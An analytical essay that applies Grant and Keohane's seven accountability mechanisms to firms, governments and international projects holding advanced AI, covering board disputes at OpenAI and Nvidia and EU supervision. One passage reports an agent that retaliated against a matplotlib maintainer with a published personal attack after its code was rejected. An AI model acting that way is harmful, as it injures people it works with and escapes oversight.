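# Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms applied to governments, firms and international bodies that hold advanced AI

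## Grant and Keohane's account of accountability, and who holds advanced AI

Accountability in world politics means holding powerful organizations to standards of conduct, and penalizing them when they fall short, without a world government to do so. Inside a democracy, voters, courts and legislatures do this. It is much less clear who has the right to judge whom between states, or between a multinational firm and people in a country where it has only customers. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) identified seven accountability mechanisms that operate despite this uncertainty. Ruth Grant taught political science and philosophy at Duke University, and Robert Keohane taught international affairs at Princeton.

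Grant and Keohane were writing about a dispute over globalization. Critics called the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) unaccountable, while scholars of international relations mostly saw these organizations as weak compared with the states that had created them. World Bank staff thought the non-governmental organizations (NGOs) campaigning against them were the unaccountable ones. Grant and Keohane concluded that the two camps misunderstood each other because each had a different relationship in mind when it spoke of accountability.

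"Advanced AI" here means systems that are highly capable and general purpose, as in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). A few firms build nearly all of these systems, and the effects cross borders. Governments regulate the firms but also want the systems for themselves, and several writers would like states to build them jointly. Grant and Keohane's 2005 article is about banks, oil companies and campaign groups. Whether its seven mechanisms also apply to advanced AI depends a good deal on its definition of accountability, which is stricter than ordinary usage.

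### What counts as accountability

Grant and Keohane define one party as accountable to another when the second has the right to hold the first to a set of standards, judge whether it has met its responsibilities under them, and impose a sanction if it has not. The power-wielder is the party whose use of power is judged, and the accountability holder is the party with the right to judge and sanction it.

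Accountability depends mainly on the right to hold a power-wielder to account. That right exists only where people generally accept as legitimate the standards being applied, the power-wielder's authority to exercise its particular powers, and the accountability holder's authority to call it to account. Accountability also requires information, so that the power-wielder's conduct can be judged, and sanctions, so that the judgment has consequences. Information and sanctions are not sufficient, because a blackmailer has both and nobody would say the victim is accountable to him.

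The definition covers two kinds of abuse, the exercise of power without authority and decisions within the power-wielder's authority that the accountability holder finds unwise or unjust. An organization may therefore have to answer for its conduct even if it has broken no rule. Grant and Keohane give the example of Nike, which activists attacked in the late 1990s because its contractors used sweatshop labour. Nike had not necessarily broken any law. The activists objected that workers in the Dominican Republic or Vietnam were badly paid and worked in miserable conditions to make luxury goods that sold in rich countries for many times what they cost to produce.

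Grant and Keohane identify three sets of informal norms that can supply standards of accountability without a world legislature: human rights norms shared by elites and publics in the most powerful states, democratic principles such as the right to a voice in one's own government, and a growing intolerance of extreme economic inequality. Treaties and customary law supply further standards, as do the founding charters of international organizations, which set each organization's procedures and purposes. Where a standard has no legal form, Grant and Keohane expect accountability to work mainly through reputation and peer pressure.

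### Force, vetoes and bargains

Grant and Keohane do not count coercion alone as accountability, although politicians who bomb a country often say that they are holding its rulers accountable. In the classical European balance of power, states restrained one another by coercion or the threat of it, and a state whose treaty partner cheated had to respond on its own. No state had a recognized right to judge the others. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, a lecture that restates the argument, takes al-Qaeda as the extreme case. Its potential victims cannot hold it to account because they and it lack even a common moral vocabulary. He accepts that limiting power sometimes takes force, but argues that accountability, where people can establish it, restrains the powerful with far less harm.

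Checks and balances are another group of constraints that don't count as accountability, because they act before a decision takes effect. They prevent overreach by requiring bodies with different interests to agree. Accountability comes afterwards, when someone exposes what the power-wielder did, judges it and imposes a penalty. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check because it stops a bill before it becomes law, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it punishes past conduct. The prospect of a penalty can also prevent overreach, because an official who expects one may behave.

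Many proposals for advanced AI are checks, like a veto, rather than accountability mechanisms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches rules under which a regulator might have to approve the largest training runs before they begin, and might hold back a model's release until independent testers had passed it. Such a permit is a check, whereas penalizing the developer later for hiding a run would be accountability. A state could therefore constrain a developer tightly without ever holding it to account, and the reverse is also possible.

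Finally, Grant and Keohane exclude from their list of accountability mechanisms negotiation constraints, which are the limits an actor faces because it needs the cooperation of others. When states negotiated tariffs in the nineteenth century, each was limited in what it could get, but none had taken on prior obligations by joining a multilateral institution, so others had no such obligations to hold it to. Grant and Keohane still include these constraints in their analysis because their ultimate concern is restraining the abuse of power.

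In practice, accountability and bargaining overlap. Grant and Keohane give the example of the WTO dispute over farm subsidies, which in rich countries came to seven times the value of all official development aid. Poor countries criticized the subsidies by a standard that rich countries had invoked against one another's protectionism, and rich countries had trouble defending them. This was accountability through peers and reputation. But the poor countries also bargained, refusing to sign a trade agreement without concessions, and it is hard to say whether accountability or bargaining moved the WTO.

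### Answering to those who delegate, and to those affected

Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability does not specify who should hold the powerful accountable. They find two answers in the history of democratic thought. In the delegation model, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model, they answer to those affected by what they do.

The delegation model is based on consent. Power becomes authority when someone entitled to confer it does so for a purpose, and it stays legitimate as long as it serves that purpose. The model has two versions. In the principal–agent version, borrowed from the economics of employment, the official should do what the principal would do in the official's position, and any departure from the principal's wishes counts as failure. In the trustee version, the official has discretion and may defend an unpopular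 decision by showing that it fell within the office's authority and served its purposes. The trustee version is necessary because some officials, such as judges, must refuse what the people who appointed them want when the law requires it.

The participation model rests on the premise that no one else both knows your interests as well as you do and cares about them as much. If people should also count equally, then everyone should have an equal say in collective decisions. In the direct-democratic version, officeholders carry out the people's instructions. In the populist version, a leader or party claims to speak for the people as a whole, and the people grant further powers if they approve of the results.

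In a democracy, voters give the government its power and also live under its decisions. An election therefore makes the government accountable both to those who empower it and to those it affects, and citizens rarely need to distinguish between the two groups. Across borders, the groups are different, and the World Bank is the standard example.

Governments created the World Bank, fund it and guarantee its credit. Votes on its executive board are weighted, and the major financial powers control it. Grant and Keohane say that Joseph Stiglitz, once the Bank's chief economist, had to resign after he antagonized the US government, and that this is just what should happen if the delegation model applies. In 2000, however, the Bank published a report in favour of "empowerment" for poor people, to make public institutions more accountable to them. If that reasoning holds for a ministry in a borrowing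 country, it is hard to see why it would not also hold for the Bank. The Bank would then be accountable both to poor people and to the US Treasury Secretary, who may want opposite things. The IMF is in a similar position. To protect its lenders' money, it requires borrowers to restructure their economies, and the people who live through the restructuring then demand that it answer for the effects.

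Keohane later put the point in terms of internal accountability and external accountability, which is owed to people outside the organization or state that acts. The Bank is internally accountable to its rich shareholder states, though one might think it should also be accountable to poor farmers in developing countries. Keohane thinks external accountability matters most morally, but he doubts that exhortation will produce it, because rich states will not hand over money unless they keep substantial control of how it is used.

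One cannot simply side with the people affected, because nobody can define who they are. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and everyone who pays interest could claim one at the US Federal Reserve. Within a state, the law defines the public. No legal institution defines a global public, and few people feel they belong to one. In surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. If anything, AI makes the problem worse, because a general-purpose system may affect almost anyone in almost any way, whereas oil is a single commodity.

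The delegation model is also incomplete, because among the powerful organizations in world politics, only international ones were explicitly authorized, by states, to act abroad. No one remotely representative of humanity authorized Microsoft or the United States to do so. Someone who looks for accountability only where power was delegated will therefore scrutinize the World Bank and overlook firms and states.

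### The seven mechanisms

In place of one ideal scheme, Grant and Keohane collected the mechanisms they could already see at work.

| Mechanism | Accountability holder | Power-wielder | Cost to the power-wielder | Original example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organization | Subordinate official | Lost career opportunities | Authority of the UN Secretary-General |
| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organization and its executive head | Restraints on its ability to act; loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and IMF |
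| Fiscal | Bodies that provide the money | The body that receives it | A smaller or more restricted budget | Member states holding back their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | An official or an agency | Anything from narrower authority to criminal punishment | International Criminal Court |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Firm or government | Loss of capital, or a higher price for it | Capital markets that would not lend to the governments of developing countries in world financial crises |
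| Peer | Counterpart organizations | An organization and those who lead it | Damaged network ties, and so less support from others | A marine certification body's evaluation of the dispute between Greenpeace and Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the diffuse public | Individual or agency | Diffuse losses of reputation, prestige and self-esteem | Effects of unilateralism on US "soft power" |

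Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation. Someone grants a post, a mandate, a budget or a legal power and later checks how it was used. Market, peer and public reputational accountability involve participation, but the participants differ for each mechanism and none resemble an electorate. Grant and Keohane warn against applying this division too rigidly. Legal accountability, for instance, is partly participatory where citizens can sue the powerful. An earlier version of the table, by Keohane alone, included elections, which the two left out as irrelevant to present global institutions.

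Hierarchical accountability operates within one organization, as when a superior sacks a subordinate. In supervisory accountability, the supervisor is outside the organization it controls, as the member states are with the World Bank. The holders of market accountability are the people and institutions that invest or buy, and their displeasure takes effect through prices.

None of the article's examples shows a firm harmed by a judgment against it. The closest is the Greenpeace case. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Brent Spar, a drilling rig Shell planned to dump in the North Sea, held 5,000 tons of oil. The independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's far lower figure, so the reputation at risk was Greenpeace's. The market row lists firms as power-wielders, but even there the example concerns governments. Firms hold most advanced AI, so the list has to be extended somewhat to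 cover them. The article supports this extension, since it notes that firms face supervisory and legal accountability at home because states charter them.

### Which organizations answer for most

Grant and Keohane then asked how far the mechanisms constrain five kinds of power-wielder in their dealings across borders.

| Power-wielder | Mechanisms that apply internationally | Strength of the constraint |
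|---|---|---|
| Multilateral organizations | Supervisory, fiscal, hierarchical, reputational | Strong |
| NGOs | Peer, reputational, market | Strong when the NGO is weak, weaker when it is strong |
| Networks of officials from different governments, such as securities regulators | Peer | Quite weak, and more a matter of negotiation constraints |
| Firms | Market, reputational | Stronger for consumer brands and media firms than for anonymous firms |
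| States | Peer and reputational; supervisory and fiscal only for weak states that accepted supervision in return for support | Varies with power and interdependence; for relatively powerful states, negotiation constraints matter more |

Grant and Keohane concluded, contrary to the protesters' complaint, that multilateral organizations are generally more accountable than NGOs, firms, networks of officials and undemocratic states, and in many respects more accountable than powerful states of any kind.

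States create international organizations, appoint their boards and fund them, so these organizations are subject to supervisory and fiscal accountability from the start. At the World Bank, an executive board of state representatives makes policy, and an inspection panel checks that staff follow it. Critics who call the Bank unaccountable are really objecting that it is accountable to powerful states, whose policies they dislike.

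A firm's managers hold power delegated by stockholders, but stockholders have little reason to object when the firm profits at the expense of outsiders, so their oversight is no substitute for external accountability. Powerful states need no one's subsidy, markets constrain them little, and no strong international legal structure governs what they do (the WTO is the main exception). The remaining checks are criticism from peers and damage to reputation. Before the Iraq war of 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate, but the United States went ahead, largely immune from sanction. Democracy at home does not make a state accountable to foreigners, because answering to its own voters may lead a government to favour them.

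The article itself contains evidence against the ranking. In 2003 the One World Trust, a research organization, scored five multilateral organizations, six firms and seven NGOs on eight criteria, half concerning internal stakeholders and half external ones. Grant and Keohane report no significant difference between the three groups' composite ratings, so the multilaterals did not come out ahead, though the sample is small and the criteria are not the same as the seven mechanisms. A year after the article, Keohane wrote that the internal accountability of multilateral organizations is often very weak, and cited the UN's oil-for-food scandal. Member states had the right to supervise, but they had their own interests, including jobs for their nationals, and overlooked the irregularities.

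The table also shows that constraint weakens as an NGO or a state grows stronger. The entry for multilateral organizations has no such qualification, perhaps because none of them had ever been strong. Keohane says much the same in passing when he remarks that they are "much too weak to be so arrogant" as their critics suppose. If their accountability depends on their weakness, the finding about them may not apply to an international organization that holds a very powerful technology.

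### Firms, governments and international bodies

An AI holder is an organization that can decide how to train, use, release or shut down an advanced AI system, even if it doesn't own the system. For example, a ministry is an AI holder if it runs its own copy of a purchased model and sets the terms on which its officials use it. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for a recipe is only a user. Two organizations can be AI holders of the same system if one trained it and the other can order it shut down.

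Most holders of advanced AI are firms. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI development as concentrated in a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. Cost explains much of this concentration. Belfield (2024) put the cost of a frontier training run at 10 to 100 million dollars and expected it to reach 10 to 100 billion within a decade if the trend held. Universities and start-ups cannot pay that on their own, and he thought international governance could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. In Grant and Keohane's (2005) terms, the people affected by these firms' power did not delegate it to them.

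Governments hold firms accountable, but they also wield power through AI and can be held accountable for it. They charter firms, legislate for them, inspect them and prosecute them, which makes a government the most obvious accountability holder a firm has. Tallberg and colleagues recall two cases, from before the present generation of AI systems, in which the power-wielder that had to answer was a government rather than a firm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, built to detect mistaken social security payments, led the government to issue 400,000 welfare debts that it later had to rescind. Dutch authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly told families to repay child benefits and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. The Dutch government eventually resigned over it.

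A government could also go further and take over frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The Defense Production Act lets the President control the distribution of materials and services essential to such an effort. If the project monopolized the necessary computing power, it could in effect ban large training runs anywhere else without any formal nationalization. Read literally, the Act appears to allow this, but whether the President could do it in practice without Congress or the courts is contested, and experts disagree about how likely it is. If it happened, the government would change from the main body holding AI firms to account into the main power-wielder, and Congress, the courts, the electorate or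 actors abroad would have to hold it to account.

Ordinary regulation already has this double effect in less dramatic ways. An order to withdraw a model sanctions the developer, but for a hospital in another country that relied on the model, it is also an exercise of power by a foreign state in which the hospital has no vote.

Of the three kinds of holder, only the international body, an organization created by states, has no current example. International organizations are active in AI governance, but they assess, advise and set standards. Tallberg and colleagues, using a Council of Europe inventory, count 166 AI governance initiatives by international organizations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. Ho and colleagues mapped what international organizations were doing in 2023. They found the OECD, the G7 and others building consensus about risks and opportunities,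 and two standards organizations writing norms, but listed no existing body that develops frontier AI. National institutes do most of the testing that has developed since, and Belfield describes them as linked in an international network.

Two recent projects come closer. In October 2026 CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva, agreed with the French company Mistral to build a model called Flare. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, it will learn from simulated particle collisions rather than text, so it is not general purpose. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the more ambitious European Future AI Initiative. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the plan is for a non-profit laboratory that chooses its own projects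 and hires its own researchers, with a consortium of states as its shareholder.

The states are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised support that they value at 800 million euros. Nobody has yet settled the licences for the laboratory's models. Work should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The consortium and the laboratory still have to be legally established. If the laboratory builds an advanced system, it will be the first AI holder of its kind.

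Until then the case rests on proposals. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a "CERN for AI", and sorted the existing visions into five concepts. The Frontier AI Collaborative, proposed by Ho and colleagues, is at the modest end. It would be a partnership between states and industry, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, that would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them. In their more speculative version, it might also steady an AI race by giving strong technology to a neutral coalition.

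Belfield proposes a joint venture of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. He thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better precedent than CERN, because advanced AI has military uses and because he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of racing and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. Private projects rank first only on feasibility, and national ones only on security. These rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate. The first place for legitimacy depends on several democratically accountable governments forming the project, which is reasoning from the delegation model. Citizens of countries outside the alliance would also be affected,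 and the participation model would give them a claim that this design does not meet.

Forethought, a research organization, has proposed an international project to develop AGI. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat as a precedent, on the ground that AGI will probably be used more for commerce than for war or science. Intelsat is the international organization that states founded to establish and own a global satellite system. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the project would have a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in effect, and would reduce the risk of the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly is supposed to prevent one state from abusing its power, but it would also leave the project without peers to criticize it or competitors its customers could turn to.

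A joint project could become less accountable to its member states as it succeeded. By the 2005 ranking, it would start out as the most accountable holder of AI, since states would create it, fund it and sit on its board. But the World Bank answers to its members because it needs them, and a body that led the world in AI might need its members less each year, particularly if it sold its services as Intelsat did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one possible way out of a treaty restricting AI development, but lists as a drawback that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory state. The members might still control it by acting together, though it is uncertain that they would, given what happened when many states jointly supervised the UN secretariat.

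### Four questions for each mechanism

Whether a mechanism reaches a given AI holder depends on who may judge the holder, by what standard, with what information and with what sanction. In the supervision of the World Bank, for example, the member states judge through the executive board. The standards are the Bank's articles and policies, the information comes from its staff and the inspection panel, and the sanctions go as far as removing the executive head from office. If any one of these were missing, there might still be influence, but not accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense.

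The answers to the first two questions must be generally recognized. Others have to accept both the party judging a firm or government and the standard it applies. Where they do not, as in the argument over Iraq, even loud criticism may do its target little harm.

Whether the necessary information is available will vary with the mechanism. A superior or a supervisory board can work from confidential reports, but Grant and Keohane hold that market, peer and reputational accountability need information to be widely available. In 2005 they thought information might be the easiest component to get, because web sites were so cheap that no organization could claim it couldn't afford to publish. Holders of advanced AI can cite security, which is a stronger reason to withhold information than expense. Belfield ranks a national project first for security because it can impose strict controls on staff,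 buildings and networks, and controls that stop a thief from copying a model will probably also keep much from the public. Grant and Keohane already considered sanctions the weak point in 2005, since only the powerful can carry them out.

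## Hierarchical accountability: superiors over subordinates

Hierarchical accountability is the control that superiors have over their subordinates within one organization. Grant and Keohane expect to find it in virtually any large organization, including multilateral ones such as the UN. A superior can remove subordinates from office, narrow their tasks and discretion, or change their pay. The head of an AI laboratory exercises this control by taking a careless engineer off a project. A government agency's order to stop the project would be supervisory accountability, because the agency is outside the laboratory.

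Inside an organization, employees usually accept that a manager may assess their work. The manager can demand reports that outsiders never see, and dismissal is a serious penalty. But the organization itself sets the standard for their work, so an engineer can meet it by releasing a dangerous model on instructions and fail it by refusing. Hierarchical accountability therefore makes an organization do what its leaders want, and it protects outsiders only as far as the leaders want to protect them.

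Hierarchical accountability also does not reach the people at the top of an organization. A chief executive answers to the board of directors, but nobody inside the firm is superior to the board. Shareholders elect the directors of most firms, and foundations or trusts have some influence over some AI developers, but they act through other mechanisms. A head of government has no superior within the government, and the executive head of an international organization has none within its secretariat. People near the top usually make the most important decisions, such as whether to train or release an advanced AI system, so the mechanism is weakest over them.

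### Boards and chief executives

The last link in a firm's hierarchy is between the board and the chief executive, and two boards in the AI industry have tested it in public. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their announcement said, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid with them and that this had hindered their work. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

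Staff and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was chief executive again within five days of his removal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Three years later, Action News Jax attributed his return to the employees' revolt.

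The directors' reversal is defensible because their authority extended only to OpenAI. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar systems there, and the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company. But the nonprofit was in charge so that it could put the mission before the company's commercial interests, and a chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less to fear from the next. A law firm later reviewed the affair for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the directors had the right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

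Something similar happened at Nvidia in November 2026. The board had opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Huang resigned as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia is a marginal case of an AI holder because it mainly supplies chips to the firms that build AI, but its directors have the same relationship to their chief executive as those firms' directors have to theirs.

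On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Mint's *End of the road for Jensen Huang?* reported that the board had hired a search firm to find a successor and that a law firm's investigation would probably take four to six weeks. Five days later, with the investigation still going on, the directors voted unanimously to take him back. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* cites a regulatory filing that dates the vote to 22 November, and the company announced it on the 23rd.

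In between, the US president and vice president had pressed for Huang's return. TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* quotes an interview in which Donald Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them." Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, which he did not confirm. Vice President JD Vance's part is less clear. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that Vance had made the president's case to the board. Huang later testified that Vance had called him and offered the board access to officials who could give assurances about national security. IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* points out that this testimony does not establish whether Vance contacted the directors himself.

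Trump and Vance had their own reasons. Both were convinced that only Huang could protect American open-weight models, which anyone may download and adapt, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*. Trump also conceded that the fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking.

The directors had reasons to change their minds. Nvidia lost roughly a trillion dollars in market value in the days after the resignation, which a board that answers to stockholders could hardly ignore. When it announced Huang's return, the shares closed 31 percent higher. Staff and investors had also signed a petition asking the board to restore Huang while the investigation proceeded. Business Standard's *Nvidia board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* reported the organizers' complaint that he had lost his post without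 "meaningful due process" and that nobody had shown them evidence for the central allegation. Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026) reported that the board kept the investigation open and had recently formed a committee on national security and export controls.

The case against the reversal is that the board took Huang back before its own inquiry had reported. The administration said it had no evidence of unlawful conduct, but a board may also judge lawful conduct, and this board's concerns included candour. Huang told senators in December that he had not volunteered the personal matters at issue to the directors, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). The board said it was satisfied with his candour but did not explain why, an omission the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk criticised in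 Boyle, Green and Trentmann's *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*. The board also did not disclose what the officials had told it, so outsiders cannot check whether the officials' assurances answered its concerns.

Trump acted as if he were the board's superior, as he had with Intel. In 2025 he publicly called for Intel to fire its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and relented after other executives, including Huang, vouched for Tan, according to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct*. But a president has no generally recognized right to choose the head of a private company, and several of the governance scholars Boyle and colleagues interviewed objected for that reason. By Grant and Keohane's definition, his intervention with the board was influence over an accountability holder, and it lifted a sanction.

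The boards of OpenAI and Nvidia could both remove their chief executive, but neither could manage without him for two weeks. Nvidia's board had not identified a successor in advance, which Boyle and colleagues count among a board's primary responsibilities. Both boards also relied on the chief executive for information about what he was doing, and both had found it incomplete. That would matter at least as much if the missing information concerned a dangerous model. These two cases do not show that boards are generally powerless, because dismissals that hold attract less attention, and Altman and Huang were both co-founders with unusually devoted supporters. But AI firms have many such leaders. At Nvidia, the chief executive may even have had power over the board. A person familiar with the company's leadership told Boyle and colleagues that directors could be vulnerable if Huang chose to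 retaliate.

### From a program office to the president

A government's chain of command is longer and usually stricter. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community, leads it. Its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

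An official who runs an AI program in Michael's part of the Pentagon answers through several grades to Michael, who answers to the head of the department, who answers to the president. The task force adds a shorter route from Michael to the president, through Clayton and Wiles. At each step a superior can reassign or dismiss the person below, or at least end a promising career. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for superiors than for the public, because those with the right clearance can read classified reports. If the official gives a system access to data it should not have, a superior can find out and act.

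The task force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It does not run or regulate AI systems. If a Pentagon system caused harm, Clayton could say that the program belonged to the Pentagon, and Michael could say that he had followed the task force's policy. Grant and Keohane observe that delegating particular powers to particular officeholders makes it clear whom to blame. A coordinating group makes this less clear unless someone writes down who decides what.

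Superiors also set the standard by which subordinates are judged. Trump gave the group the task of keeping America ahead in "Super Intelligence" and protecting the interests of all Americans. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". By this standard, an official who delayed a program because it might harm people abroad could well be failing at the job, and foreigners would gain nothing from the hierarchy even though it was working perfectly.

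Hierarchical accountability would help even less if the president were the one abusing the AI system. Officials who carried out the president's order would keep their posts, and those who refused could lose them. The president has no superior within the executive branch, so the hierarchy that disciplines a program manager cannot discipline the president. Congress can impeach a president, but it does so as a separate branch of government.

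### A secretary-general and the staff

Grant and Keohane illustrate hierarchical accountability with the UN Secretary-General's authority over staff. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organization's chief administrative officer, who appoints staff under rules set by the General Assembly. It also forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, so on paper a UN official has a single superior, regardless of nationality.

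An international AI laboratory would need hierarchical accountability more than most bodies, because its director must be able to dismiss a researcher who copied a model for their home government. But member states like to place their own nationals, as they did in the UN secretariat at the time of the oil-for-food scandal. Staff whom states lent to the laboratory for a few years would depend on their home ministries for their later careers, and the director could do little more than send them back. A director could discipline permanent staff more easily. The planned European laboratory is supposed to hire its own researchers, which would help.

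Dismissal is also a mild penalty for people whom competitors want to hire. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because another company had promised them jobs. The best researchers at an international laboratory that paid public salaries might mind dismissal even less, unless security rules kept them from similar work elsewhere. Only a body with a monopoly on advanced AI could end a researcher's career in the field by dismissing them, and its director would have no superior inside it.

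### Subordinates with no career to lose

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human intervention, now do some of the work of junior staff. A superior cannot cut an agent's salary or damage its career with a bad reference. The superior can still control the agent effectively by narrowing its permissions, retraining it or switching it off. But these measures do not deter agents as the threat of dismissal deters an official, and switching off one agent does not give the others a reason to be careful.

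Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, accountability is impossible unless the arrangement changes. Their database search returned 472 publications, and after screening these and following up citations, they analyzed 15 papers. They then reanalyzed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side. From this material they derived nine categories of conditions, divided into 20 themes, and turned each theme into a diagnostic question.

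Two of the categories are directly relevant to agents as subordinates. "Sanction incapacity" means that the actor at the centre of a claim cannot be penalized, for instance because it is not a legal person and so cannot be sued or fined. "Moral incapacity" means that the actor cannot understand or internalize consequences. The authors treat the first as following logically from the second. In eight interview passages, interviewees asserted that AI systems cannot be sanctioned without giving a legal or moral reason, whereas no passage in the 15 papers made this claim without a reason. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

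A trial of the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him before anyone could have intervened. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person operating the agent.

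The study maps these conditions better than it shows how common they are. One author coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements in discussion without measuring how far independent coders agreed. By the study's own account, the passage counts indicate grounding in the material, not prevalence. The team chose OpenClaw because it was a compelling illustration, and relied on three public sources about it. The claim that agents lack any capacity for punishment is also philosophical, and 27 interviews with practitioners cannot settle it, though it fits how organizations treat their software today.

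OpenClaw's missing operator is also unusual among AI holders. In a firm or a ministry, someone with a manager approved the agent and set its permissions. That person can lose their job over what the agent does, much as one interviewee suggested that an owner answers for a dog that bites. This works if the person could have prevented the harm. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene, and only six passages in their material concern it. Nominal responsibility could become a larger problem where one employee oversees hundreds of agents that act faster than anyone can read. Dismissing that employee would not make the agents any safer.

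Replacing staff with agents would also remove a limit on the people at the top. Leaders need their subordinates' cooperation, and subordinates can refuse, resign or tell someone outside. Agents may refuse some orders too, but only where their training leads them to, and whoever controls the training can change that. If agents had been doing most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the threat by 700 employees to leave would have put less pressure on the directors, who might have kept Altman out. A chief executive or president with such a workforce could also give an abusive order that no one would be willing to disobey.

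## Supervisory accountability: one organization over another

In Grant and Keohane's supervisory accountability, one organization acts as principal over another, as the World Bank's executive board does over the Bank. Nobody inside an organization outranks its leaders, so another organization has to hold them to account.

The World Bank's board has a mandate under the Bank's articles, gets information from the staff and the inspection panel, and can narrow the Bank's work or remove its president. A supervisor of an organization that holds advanced AI also needs a mandate, information and the power to enforce its decisions.

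A firm's usual supervisor is a regulator, a principal with less control over the firm than the World Bank's board has over the Bank. The board decides what the Bank should do, whereas a regulator lets a firm choose its own products and intervenes when the firm crosses a limit.

### Regulators over firms

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a developer with a turnover of 50 billion could be fined up to 1.5 billion.

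Many of the leading developers are American, and no European government chartered them. The European Commission has power over them because they want to sell in Europe. In 2005 Grant and Keohane thought that firms operating abroad faced only market and reputational pressure, so a foreign regulator with this power adds to their account. Through the Commission, Californian companies have some external accountability to people in the EU. People in Kenya get none from this arrangement unless a company changes its model everywhere to satisfy the Commission.

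The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, starting with requests for information. It can demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the provider's model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent its first requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the leading developers had to explain their security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. More than 30 other companies had to supply summaries of their training data, which they had not published.

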